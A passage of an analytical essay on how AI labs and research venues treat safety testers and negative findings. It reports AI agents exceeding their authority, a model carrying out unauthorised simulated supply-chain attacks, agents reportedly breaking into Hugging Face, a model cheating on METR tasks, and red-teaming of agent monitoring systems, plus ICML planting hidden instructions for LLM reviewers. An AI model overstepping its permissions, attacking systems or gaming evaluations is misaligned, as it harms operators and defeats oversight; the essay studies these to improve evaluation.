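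To act on these findings, OpenAI had to shelve a model it had designed to do more complex work with less help. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less likely than before to give up on hard tasks. But it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority, Jain said in a statement quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

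So internal tests can stop a major release, but testers don't necessarily have a veto. The published accounts leave out who made the decision and whether anybody argued for going ahead. The flaws would also have annoyed paying customers, who want an agent that does what they asked and reports it truthfully. OpenAI was already under intense scrutiny because its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. A tester who found an equally serious flaw in a model that customers liked, when the company was under less scrutiny, might have had less influence.

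OpenAI had already released an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI found that it was more likely than two of its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain. A company can respond to a bad result by adding safeguards or restricting access, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored a warning.

Testers also have trouble proving what a result means outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it was very difficult to make sure results are informative much beyond a test's specific settings. Cryptographers who recover a secret key don't have this problem. A manager who wants to release a model can accept a red-teamer's finding and still argue, sometimes correctly, that the failure won't happen in ordinary use.

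The person arguing for caution may not stay in the job for long. OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in December 2023 to track catastrophic risks. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the team lost two leaders within a year and a half. The company reassigned Aleksander Mądry to work on AI reasoning in July 2024. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later became an intern on a healthcare team, saying he wanted to return to building things. OpenAI then divided the work among several teams. Candela's move looks voluntary, and neither move was necessarily a punishment, but frequent changes make it harder for anyone to build the authority to say no.

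### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in the same week that it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, an outside non-profit that studied the attack.

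In a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR. He said that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

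OpenAI disputes all of this, saying that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Companies need to protect confidential information, and an employee can be right about safety and still break a legitimate rule.

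The effect on other employees depends more on what they can learn from the case than on who is right. If OpenAI had explained which disclosure broke which rule, its remaining staff could avoid making the same mistake. Without that explanation, their safest course is to tell outside evaluators as little as possible. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak freely, though the researchers aren't neutral witnesses, since OpenAI dismissed them.

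In the builder's model, dismissal adds a large cost to reporting a flaw. Suppose a tester who earns $370,000 thinks raising an unwelcome finding brings a 2% risk of dismissal, followed by six months without work. The expected loss is 0.02 × $185,000 = $3,700, excluding equity. The tester might accept that, but a 20% risk would raise the expected loss to $37,000 and make keeping quiet tempting. These probabilities are invented, but staff have to make some such estimate, and a dismissal without a clear public explanation is likely to raise it.

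### Who pays the outside evaluators

An AI company can't fire outside evaluators, but it can deny them access to unreleased models and internal records. METR is funded by donations from foundations and individuals. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models. METR's *Updates* records funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

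UK AISI evaluates models and helps fund METR. As a government body, it doesn't have to win business from the companies whose models it tests. Its unfavourable finding about GPT-6 Astra became public, which is some evidence that it can report bad news. Like METR, though, it can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it.

METR has published many unfavorable findings about AI laboratories. In May 2026, it wrote about part of an Anthropic risk report that "we do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed. METR staff have also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and another three attacking OpenAI's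 with someone from Redwood. They found new weaknesses each time and published both reports.

The following month, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR said none of these figures was a robust measurement.

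OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve that report before METR could publish it. METR said that it understood the review to be about confidential information and had not changed any conclusions as a result. But it said OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. These caveats are worth including whenever the results are quoted.

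A company can stop inviting a harsh critic without giving a reason, so an evaluator may choose milder topics or wording to keep its access. Nobody can observe the bad news that an evaluator decides not to look for. METR is less exposed to this pressure than a small organisation would be. Four companies took part in the pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so losing one would not have ended its work. METR also stated in the report that, except where noted, the companies had not redacted anything important to its conclusions.

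### The pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic carried out more of its pledge than OpenAI did. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, by 15 October six METR employees had desks, company computers and access to internal systems. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

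Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks and incidents. It can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR may publicly object to them without revealing the withheld information. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a source said Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on. Anthropic also invited METR in after METR had criticised its risk report. This single case is mild evidence that evaluators don't always lose access when they criticise a company.

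Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. Anthropic also named the consulting company Accenture as an evaluator and pays it directly. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. Accenture does not seem to meet that standard.

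On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that their access falls well short of an employee's. The engagements are short pilots, evaluators can't use the company's internal chat system, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers also regard the agreements as a retreat from the September pledge, while OpenAI presents them as fulfilling a separate accord it signed at the White House.

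The publication terms differ between the four. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but plans to publish some of what it learns. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI cannot demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. That protects Apollo's report better than silence would, but it does little to protect the employee who raised the matter. Employees who remember what happened to METR's main contact may decide not to raise such matters.

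## Proposals to reward careful negative findings

Evaluators inside AI companies often need permission to publish unfavorable results. Outside researchers usually don't, but they may get so little credit for such results that they never write them up. Several proposals would reward them more, with publications or money.

### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to open a "Refutations and Critiques" track, probably starting with a pilot. Researchers would submit papers arguing that earlier research, including their own, is wrong or misleading. An accepted critique would carry the same prestige as any other conference paper. The conference would link it to the paper it criticises, so that people who looked up the original would find the critique.

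Referees would apply four criteria. A critique must be rigorous, with evidence that other people can check. It must be substantive, meaning it concerns a central claim, method or assumption. It must be constructive, helping later research and avoiding personal criticism. It must also be significant, which depends on how influential the criticised work is and how much the critique changes what people believe.

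The second criterion excludes papers that only dispute who had an idea first. Orabona's complaint about an award-winning paper was partly such a dispute, but he also claimed that stronger results already existed, so referees could have disagreed about whether the complaint qualified.

The significance criterion causes more trouble for AI safety. If a company is about to deploy a safeguard from a little-known paper, referees who judge influence by citations would consider an attack that breaks it unimportant. They might prefer another critique of a famous defence that nobody uses. A conference could avoid this by counting planned deployment as influence.

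Schaeffer and colleagues would give the original authors a part in the review. Referees would check that the authors knew about the objections and had a chance to answer, and the critic and authors might exchange several rounds of argument. Anonymous review may not be possible, because the evidence can include their public exchanges. Original authors can catch mistakes in a critique, as Fort did, but giving them a fair hearing leaves less protection for a student who criticises one by name and may later need that author's good opinion.

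The proposal's main precedent is the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS created in 2021. Its organisers thought the main track's criteria suited such work badly and that researchers had too little incentive to do it. The track still exists, now called Evaluations & Datasets, which shows that a conference can make room for neglected work. But researchers who publish in a refutations track might get an acceptance and few citations, because people cite a dataset for years when they use it, and most refutations give readers nothing to use.

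Sceptics reply that the main tracks already accept strong critiques, such as the award-winning one on reinforcement learning by Agarwal and colleagues. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that critiques are harder to get through review, though they have no acceptance rates to support this. They mention Kirsch, who sent a critique to TMLR because the journal explicitly invites reproducibility studies, and still had to push back forcefully against indifferent referees.

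If they are right, a separate track could make a large difference to breakers. In the earlier example, an outsider's attempts succeed half the time and an accepted paper earns 10 units of credit. If a new track raised the acceptance rate from a quarter to a half, an attempt would be worth up to 2.5 units of effort instead of 1.25.

NeurIPS published the proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues in its 2025 track for position papers, which accepted 40 of the 496 papers it fully considered. Publishing the proposal didn't commit NeurIPS to adopting it, and no large machine-learning conference appears to have opened the track it proposes. The nearest steps are the reproducibility track, for which NeurIPS accepted 16 papers in 2026, and the new "Negative Results" paper type in the main track.

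The NeurIPS guidelines for that type require authors to explain a disappointing result through proofs, careful experiments or both, rather than just report it. Authors don't have to offer a remedy. A surprising result still doesn't qualify if few people would need it.

NeurIPS (2026) gives two papers as examples. One proved that a risk score can't satisfy several reasonable definitions of fairness at once. The other showed that the usual explanations of why models perform well on unfamiliar data don't work for neural networks. Both changed how researchers thought about a whole subject, and neither broke a particular published method. The comparison of sparse autoencoders with simple baselines might have qualified, but Carlini's break of Sabre almost certainly wouldn't have. Authors also can't change a paper's type after submitting it, so someone who misjudges whether a paper qualifies may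 have to wait for another conference.

### Accepting a study before anyone knows the result

Some journals decide whether to publish a study before the researchers run it, a format psychologists call a registered report. The researchers submit their question, method and planned analysis, and referees can ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the finished study whatever the outcome, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

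The best evidence for registered reports is a comparison of psychology papers by Scheel and colleagues, which Lee cites. They found positive results in 44% of 71 registered reports and 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Chance can't explain so large a gap in samples this size, though researchers' choice of which ideas to submit may explain some of it.

Machine-learning researchers have tried the format at workshops, including ones at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021, where authors submitted plans without results. The main conferences haven't adopted it.

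The promise to publish makes N equal to V in the model of the builder's choice. In the first situation in the table, where flaws rarely come out, the builder then loses only

0.5 × 0.8 × (10 + 0.2 × 5 − 10) − 1 = −0.6

by testing, compared with 4.2 before. What remains is mostly the effort of the test, and the plan obliges the builder to make that effort anyway. The benefit depends on referees insisting on a strong test.

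An adaptive evaluation changes as each attack fails, so researchers cannot specify the winning attack in a plan written beforehand. The plan could instead set what the attacker may change, how many hours the attacker gets and what counts as success.

Cheating is also easier than in psychology, where a study that requires recruiting hundreds of people is hard to run in secret first. A researcher building an AI method can often run an experiment overnight, see that it worked, and then submit it as a plan. Timing is another problem, because NeurIPS takes about four months to reach a decision and a second review stage would add more. TMLR's continuous reviewing would suit the format better.

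### Paying people to check papers

Registered reports don't address flaws in papers that are already published. In 2024, psychologists at the University of Bern started ERROR, a programme that applies the idea of software bug bounties to published research. When it began, a reviewer could earn up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper and a bonus of up to 2,500 francs for finding errors, depending on their severity. Authors who took part received 250 francs, and another 250 if the reviewer found only minor errors or none.

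The fixed fee pays the reviewer for a competent search even if it finds nothing, which most AI bounties don't do. The bonus still gives the reviewer a reason to exaggerate errors, so someone else has to judge how serious each one is.

The programme needs the authors' agreement, because reviewers may need their data and code. An author who already suspects a mistake has little reason to risk a retraction for 500 francs. The papers that reviewers check are therefore probably more reliable than average, and a low error rate among them would be weak evidence about psychology as a whole. The programme is also small, with about 100 papers planned over four years.

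A cheaper version would offer recognition instead of money. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) proposes that machine-learning journals and conferences accept reports from anyone who has independently checked a published paper's code. The proposal builds on badges that some publishers already award to papers whose code or results have passed a check. To show the need for this, the paper cites a survey that found 648 papers with data leakage, a mistake in which information from the test data gets into training and makes a model look better than it is.

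Paid or credited checkers are well suited to finding leakage because a careful person can find it by reading code. They are also well suited to checking a claim like Sabre's, which breaks a limit that anyone can work out. Such checks would be less useful for a defence whose code matches the paper's description but which fails against a new attack. Finding that attack may take weeks, and few good breakers would do it for what a code review pays.

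### Grants that pay for an opponent

A funder that gives a builder a grant to develop a safeguard could set aside part of the money to pay somebody independent to attack the result. The US defence research agency DARPA did something similar in GARD, a programme announced in 2019 that funded some teams to build defences for machine-learning models and others to evaluate them. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between defences developed with a paid attacker and similar ones developed without one.

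The sums need not be large. If a funder reserved 10% of a $200,000 grant, the $20,000 would pay a breaker for just under three weeks at $370,000 a year, the midpoint salary for OpenAI's red-teaming researchers. METR staff took about as long to find new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents. At a total cost of $100,000 a year, which is closer to what a university might pay, the money would last more than ten weeks.

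This arrangement suits students and independent researchers better than a bounty does, since they get paid even if the safeguard holds. They would also need the right to publish. A report that three weeks of skilled attacks failed to break a safeguard is useful to anyone considering it, but a conference would probably reject the report. The funder would therefore have to publish it or require the builder to attach it to the paper about the safeguard.

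Much depends on who chooses the breaker. A builder would be tempted to pick a friend or someone who isn't very good. A funder has less reason to do so, but may not want to hear that a line of research it publicly backed has failed. The breaker may also hope for another grant from the same funder.

A paid breaker weakens the builder's incentive to avoid testing but may not remove it. Suppose the breaker raises the chance that somebody exposes a flaw from 0.2 to 0.8. In the first situation in the table, the builder's loss from testing falls from 4.2 to 3.0, so the builder still prefers not to test. Readers benefit anyway, because the breaker does the testing that the builder avoided.

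### Workshops and records of failure

Workshops are easier to start than tracks or grant schemes. In August 2026, researchers who measure internet traffic held a workshop on their own failures, ACM SIGCOMM's *ACM Workshop on Negative Results in Network Measurements (NetNeg)*. Its five papers included one on lessons from a decoy system that may not have attracted the attacks it was meant to study, and another on lessons from trying to reproduce research on machine learning for wireless networks.

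Authors could submit as little as a two-page abstract. A full write-up of a failed project can take a month or more, but a student may well have two days to spare for an abstract. The organisers asked for fundamental problems with methods and assumptions and excluded bugs and wrong settings, presumably because they wanted lessons that other people could use. In AI safety, the same rule might have excluded the one-line error in Sabre's evaluation, even though such a bug can make a useless defence look excellent.

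Machine learning had a similar outlet in 2018, when the NeurIPS workshop *Critiquing and Correcting Trends in Machine Learning* invited negative results of three or four pages. Authors didn't have to explain why a method had failed if they could show that the failure was interesting in itself. The 2026 NeurIPS main track asks for much more, so a researcher with an unexplained failure has to look for a workshop, where it will earn less credit. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams want funders to put more money into such workshops. That would help with travel and organisers' time, but it wouldn't increase the credit researchers get for publishing there.

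Lee argues that recording failures would be more useful now that language models can search a huge number of reports quickly. In the past, he says, researchers could sensibly leave failures unpublished, because finding the relevant one took longer than trying the idea again. Models trained on these records might also become better at judging which ideas will work. Lee cites research in which adding failed chemical reactions to a model's training data improved its predictions.

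He has no experiments of his own, but he suggests asking models to predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, to see whether they expect too many successes and whether records of failure correct this. Until somebody runs that test, the chemistry result is suggestive, but it comes from a field where failed experiments resemble each other much more than failed AI safety projects do.

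Chauhan tries to put a number on the distortion by subtracting the share of published claims that hold up from the share that the literature presents as successful. For psychology this gives

0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56

Chauhan then argues that AI research systems worsen the problem when they search the literature, summarise it and judge the resulting ideas. Multiplying the assumed distortion factors for these steps gives 1.4 × 1.3 × 1.2 ≈ 2.18, but the factors are loosely based on related studies, so the product isn't a measurement.

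The underlying worry is still reasonable. Chauhan's example is an AI system that looks for ways to improve self-control, finds years of encouraging psychology papers, but misses the large replication that found almost nothing. An agent planning safety research could similarly rediscover contrast-consistent search if it found the original paper but missed the later criticism.

Failure reports would need sorting to be useful. Lee would separate sound experiments with negative results from experiments with flawed methods, and group unclear cases separately. Redwood's injury classifier would belong with the unclear cases, because a different team might have made adversarial training work.

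*Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) rejects the idea of special outlets. It attributes the problem to treating a paper as a finished object. Software developers expect bugs and fix them in the next version, but a scientist who finds an error after publication can usually only issue a short correction or retract the paper. If researchers worked in public and kept a history of every version, their failures would be on record without anyone having to write them up.

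Doing research in public would save a lot of effort and might make admitting an error less frightening. It wouldn't earn researchers much credit, because few employers will read through a project's history to find a well-run experiment that failed. Some safety research also can't be done in public. For example, a team testing whether a model helps with biological weapons can't post every prompt.

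### Hostile, mistaken and easy criticism

Rewards for criticism will attract some critics with a grudge or a rival method. The 2018 workshop warned that it was "not a venue for settling scores", and Schaeffer and colleagues rely on their criterion that criticism be constructive and on the criticized authors' right of reply. Referees can enforce a polite tone but can't easily tell whether a critic picked a target out of rivalry. This matters less if the evidence is sound, since a rival's working attack refutes a claim as well as anyone else's.

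Mistaken refutations do more harm, because readers may abandon a method that works. Schaeffer and colleagues mention the attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere", in which the attackers had to correct their first figures, and propose strict review and several rounds of exchange with the method's builders. These exchanges would need a deadline, because otherwise a builder could delay a correct refutation by sending one revision after another, as Sabre's builders did to Carlini. The 90 days that Project Zero gives software developers would probably be enough for most papers.

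Breakers who need publications also have a reason to choose weak targets. A student who breaks five poor defences in a year may have a longer CV than one who spends it failing to break a single good one. A refutations track might encourage this unless referees took the significance criterion seriously. Grants and paid checking handle the problem better, because the funder can choose the target first and pay the same fee however hard it is to break.

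Easy breaks, like Carlini's of Sabre, are still useful, and a short notice linked to the original paper might be the right reward for them. It would warn readers and give the breaker something to list on a CV, without taking a place from a paper that was harder to produce.

### Machine-written reports

Cash rewards can attract many false reports when AI makes reports easy to write, as software maintainers have already found. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, ended the project's cash bounty for security flaws. By his account, more than 15% of reports had once described real flaws, but from 2025 the share was below 5%. Many of the false reports came from people who had used a language model and hadn't checked its work.

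Ending the bounty removed the incentive to submit worthless reports, but it also removed the reward for finding real flaws. A few months later, Stenberg said that many of the AI-assisted reports were now good, but there were too many of them. Better models may therefore reduce the number of false reports without reducing the work of reading reports.

Conference referees are already short of time. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 valid main-track submissions and 5,290 acceptances. If one accepted paper in a hundred attracted a refutation, a new track would receive only about 53. But if people used AI agents to criticise every accepted paper, and each critique needed three referees, the conference would need almost 16,000 more reviews.

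Many of those critiques could be wrong even if the agents were fairly accurate. Suppose agents examine 5,000 papers, of which 1,000 have a serious flaw. If they catch 60% of the flawed papers and wrongly criticize 10% of the sound ones, they produce 600 correct critiques and 400 false ones, which somebody then has to tell apart.

Referees use AI too. Lee cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, which detects AI-written text, that 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 were entirely machine-written. ICML caught some referees by hiding instructions in the papers it sent them, which told language models to include telltale phrases in their reviews. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that authors had to review in order to submit, and that ICML rejected the papers of the roughly 2% of authors it caught this way.

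Ordinary review also misses some obvious signs of careless AI use. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that the detection company GPTZero found invented references in 51 of the 4,841 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers it examined. That is only about 1%, and GPTZero was promoting a citation-checking product. But a fake reference is much easier to spot than a subtle mistake in a refutation.

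Conferences could require refutations to include evidence that a program can check. For example, someone who breaks an image defence could submit the altered images, and the conference could confirm automatically that the changes stay within the allowed limit and that the images fool the model. This would stop most false reports before they reached a referee. It would also be better than copying the NeurIPS (2026) rule for 2026 position papers, under which authors must write most of the text themselves. That rule would be hard to enforce for refutations, and it would exclude a correct break if AI had written the description.

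It wouldn't help with critiques like Farquhar and colleagues' argument about contrast-consistent search, where the scores were right but their meaning was disputed. People have to read critiques of that kind. A conference could limit how many each person may submit in a year, which would hardly affect a careful critic. A refundable deposit would also discourage mass submissions, but it would be harder on students than on well-funded laboratories.

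### Rewarding defences instead

Zhang's case for defence research suggests that the field should give more of its rewards to builders. This conflicts with rewarding breakers when the two groups compete for the same limited resource, such as a department's only open post or a conference's best paper award.

The conflict is worse if conferences encourage defences by lowering the standard for accepting them. More builders would get published, but more of their defences would be flawed, and engineers would find it harder to tell which ones to trust. Rewards for breaking defences can also do harm if they lead people who could have built something useful to pursue easy refutations instead.

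A funder can avoid much of this by making part of the builder's reward depend on surviving an attack. Suppose a paid breaker exposes flaws with probability 0.8, and a negative result is worth 6, as in the second row of the table. The builder would still lose 1.0 by testing. Now suppose that 4 of the 10 units for a published defence, perhaps a prize or the second half of a grant, arrive only if the breaker fails. Exposure then costs the builder 9 instead of 5, and the gain from testing is

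0.5 × 0.8 × (6 + 0.8 × 9 − 10) − 1 ≈ 0.3

so honest testing pays, though only just. A builder with a sound defence can still earn the full 10 units, and the breaker gets a fee either way.

Delayed rewards are hardest on students, who may be applying for jobs before anyone has attacked their defence. The breaker should therefore start as soon as the paper is accepted, and the builder should have working code ready by then.
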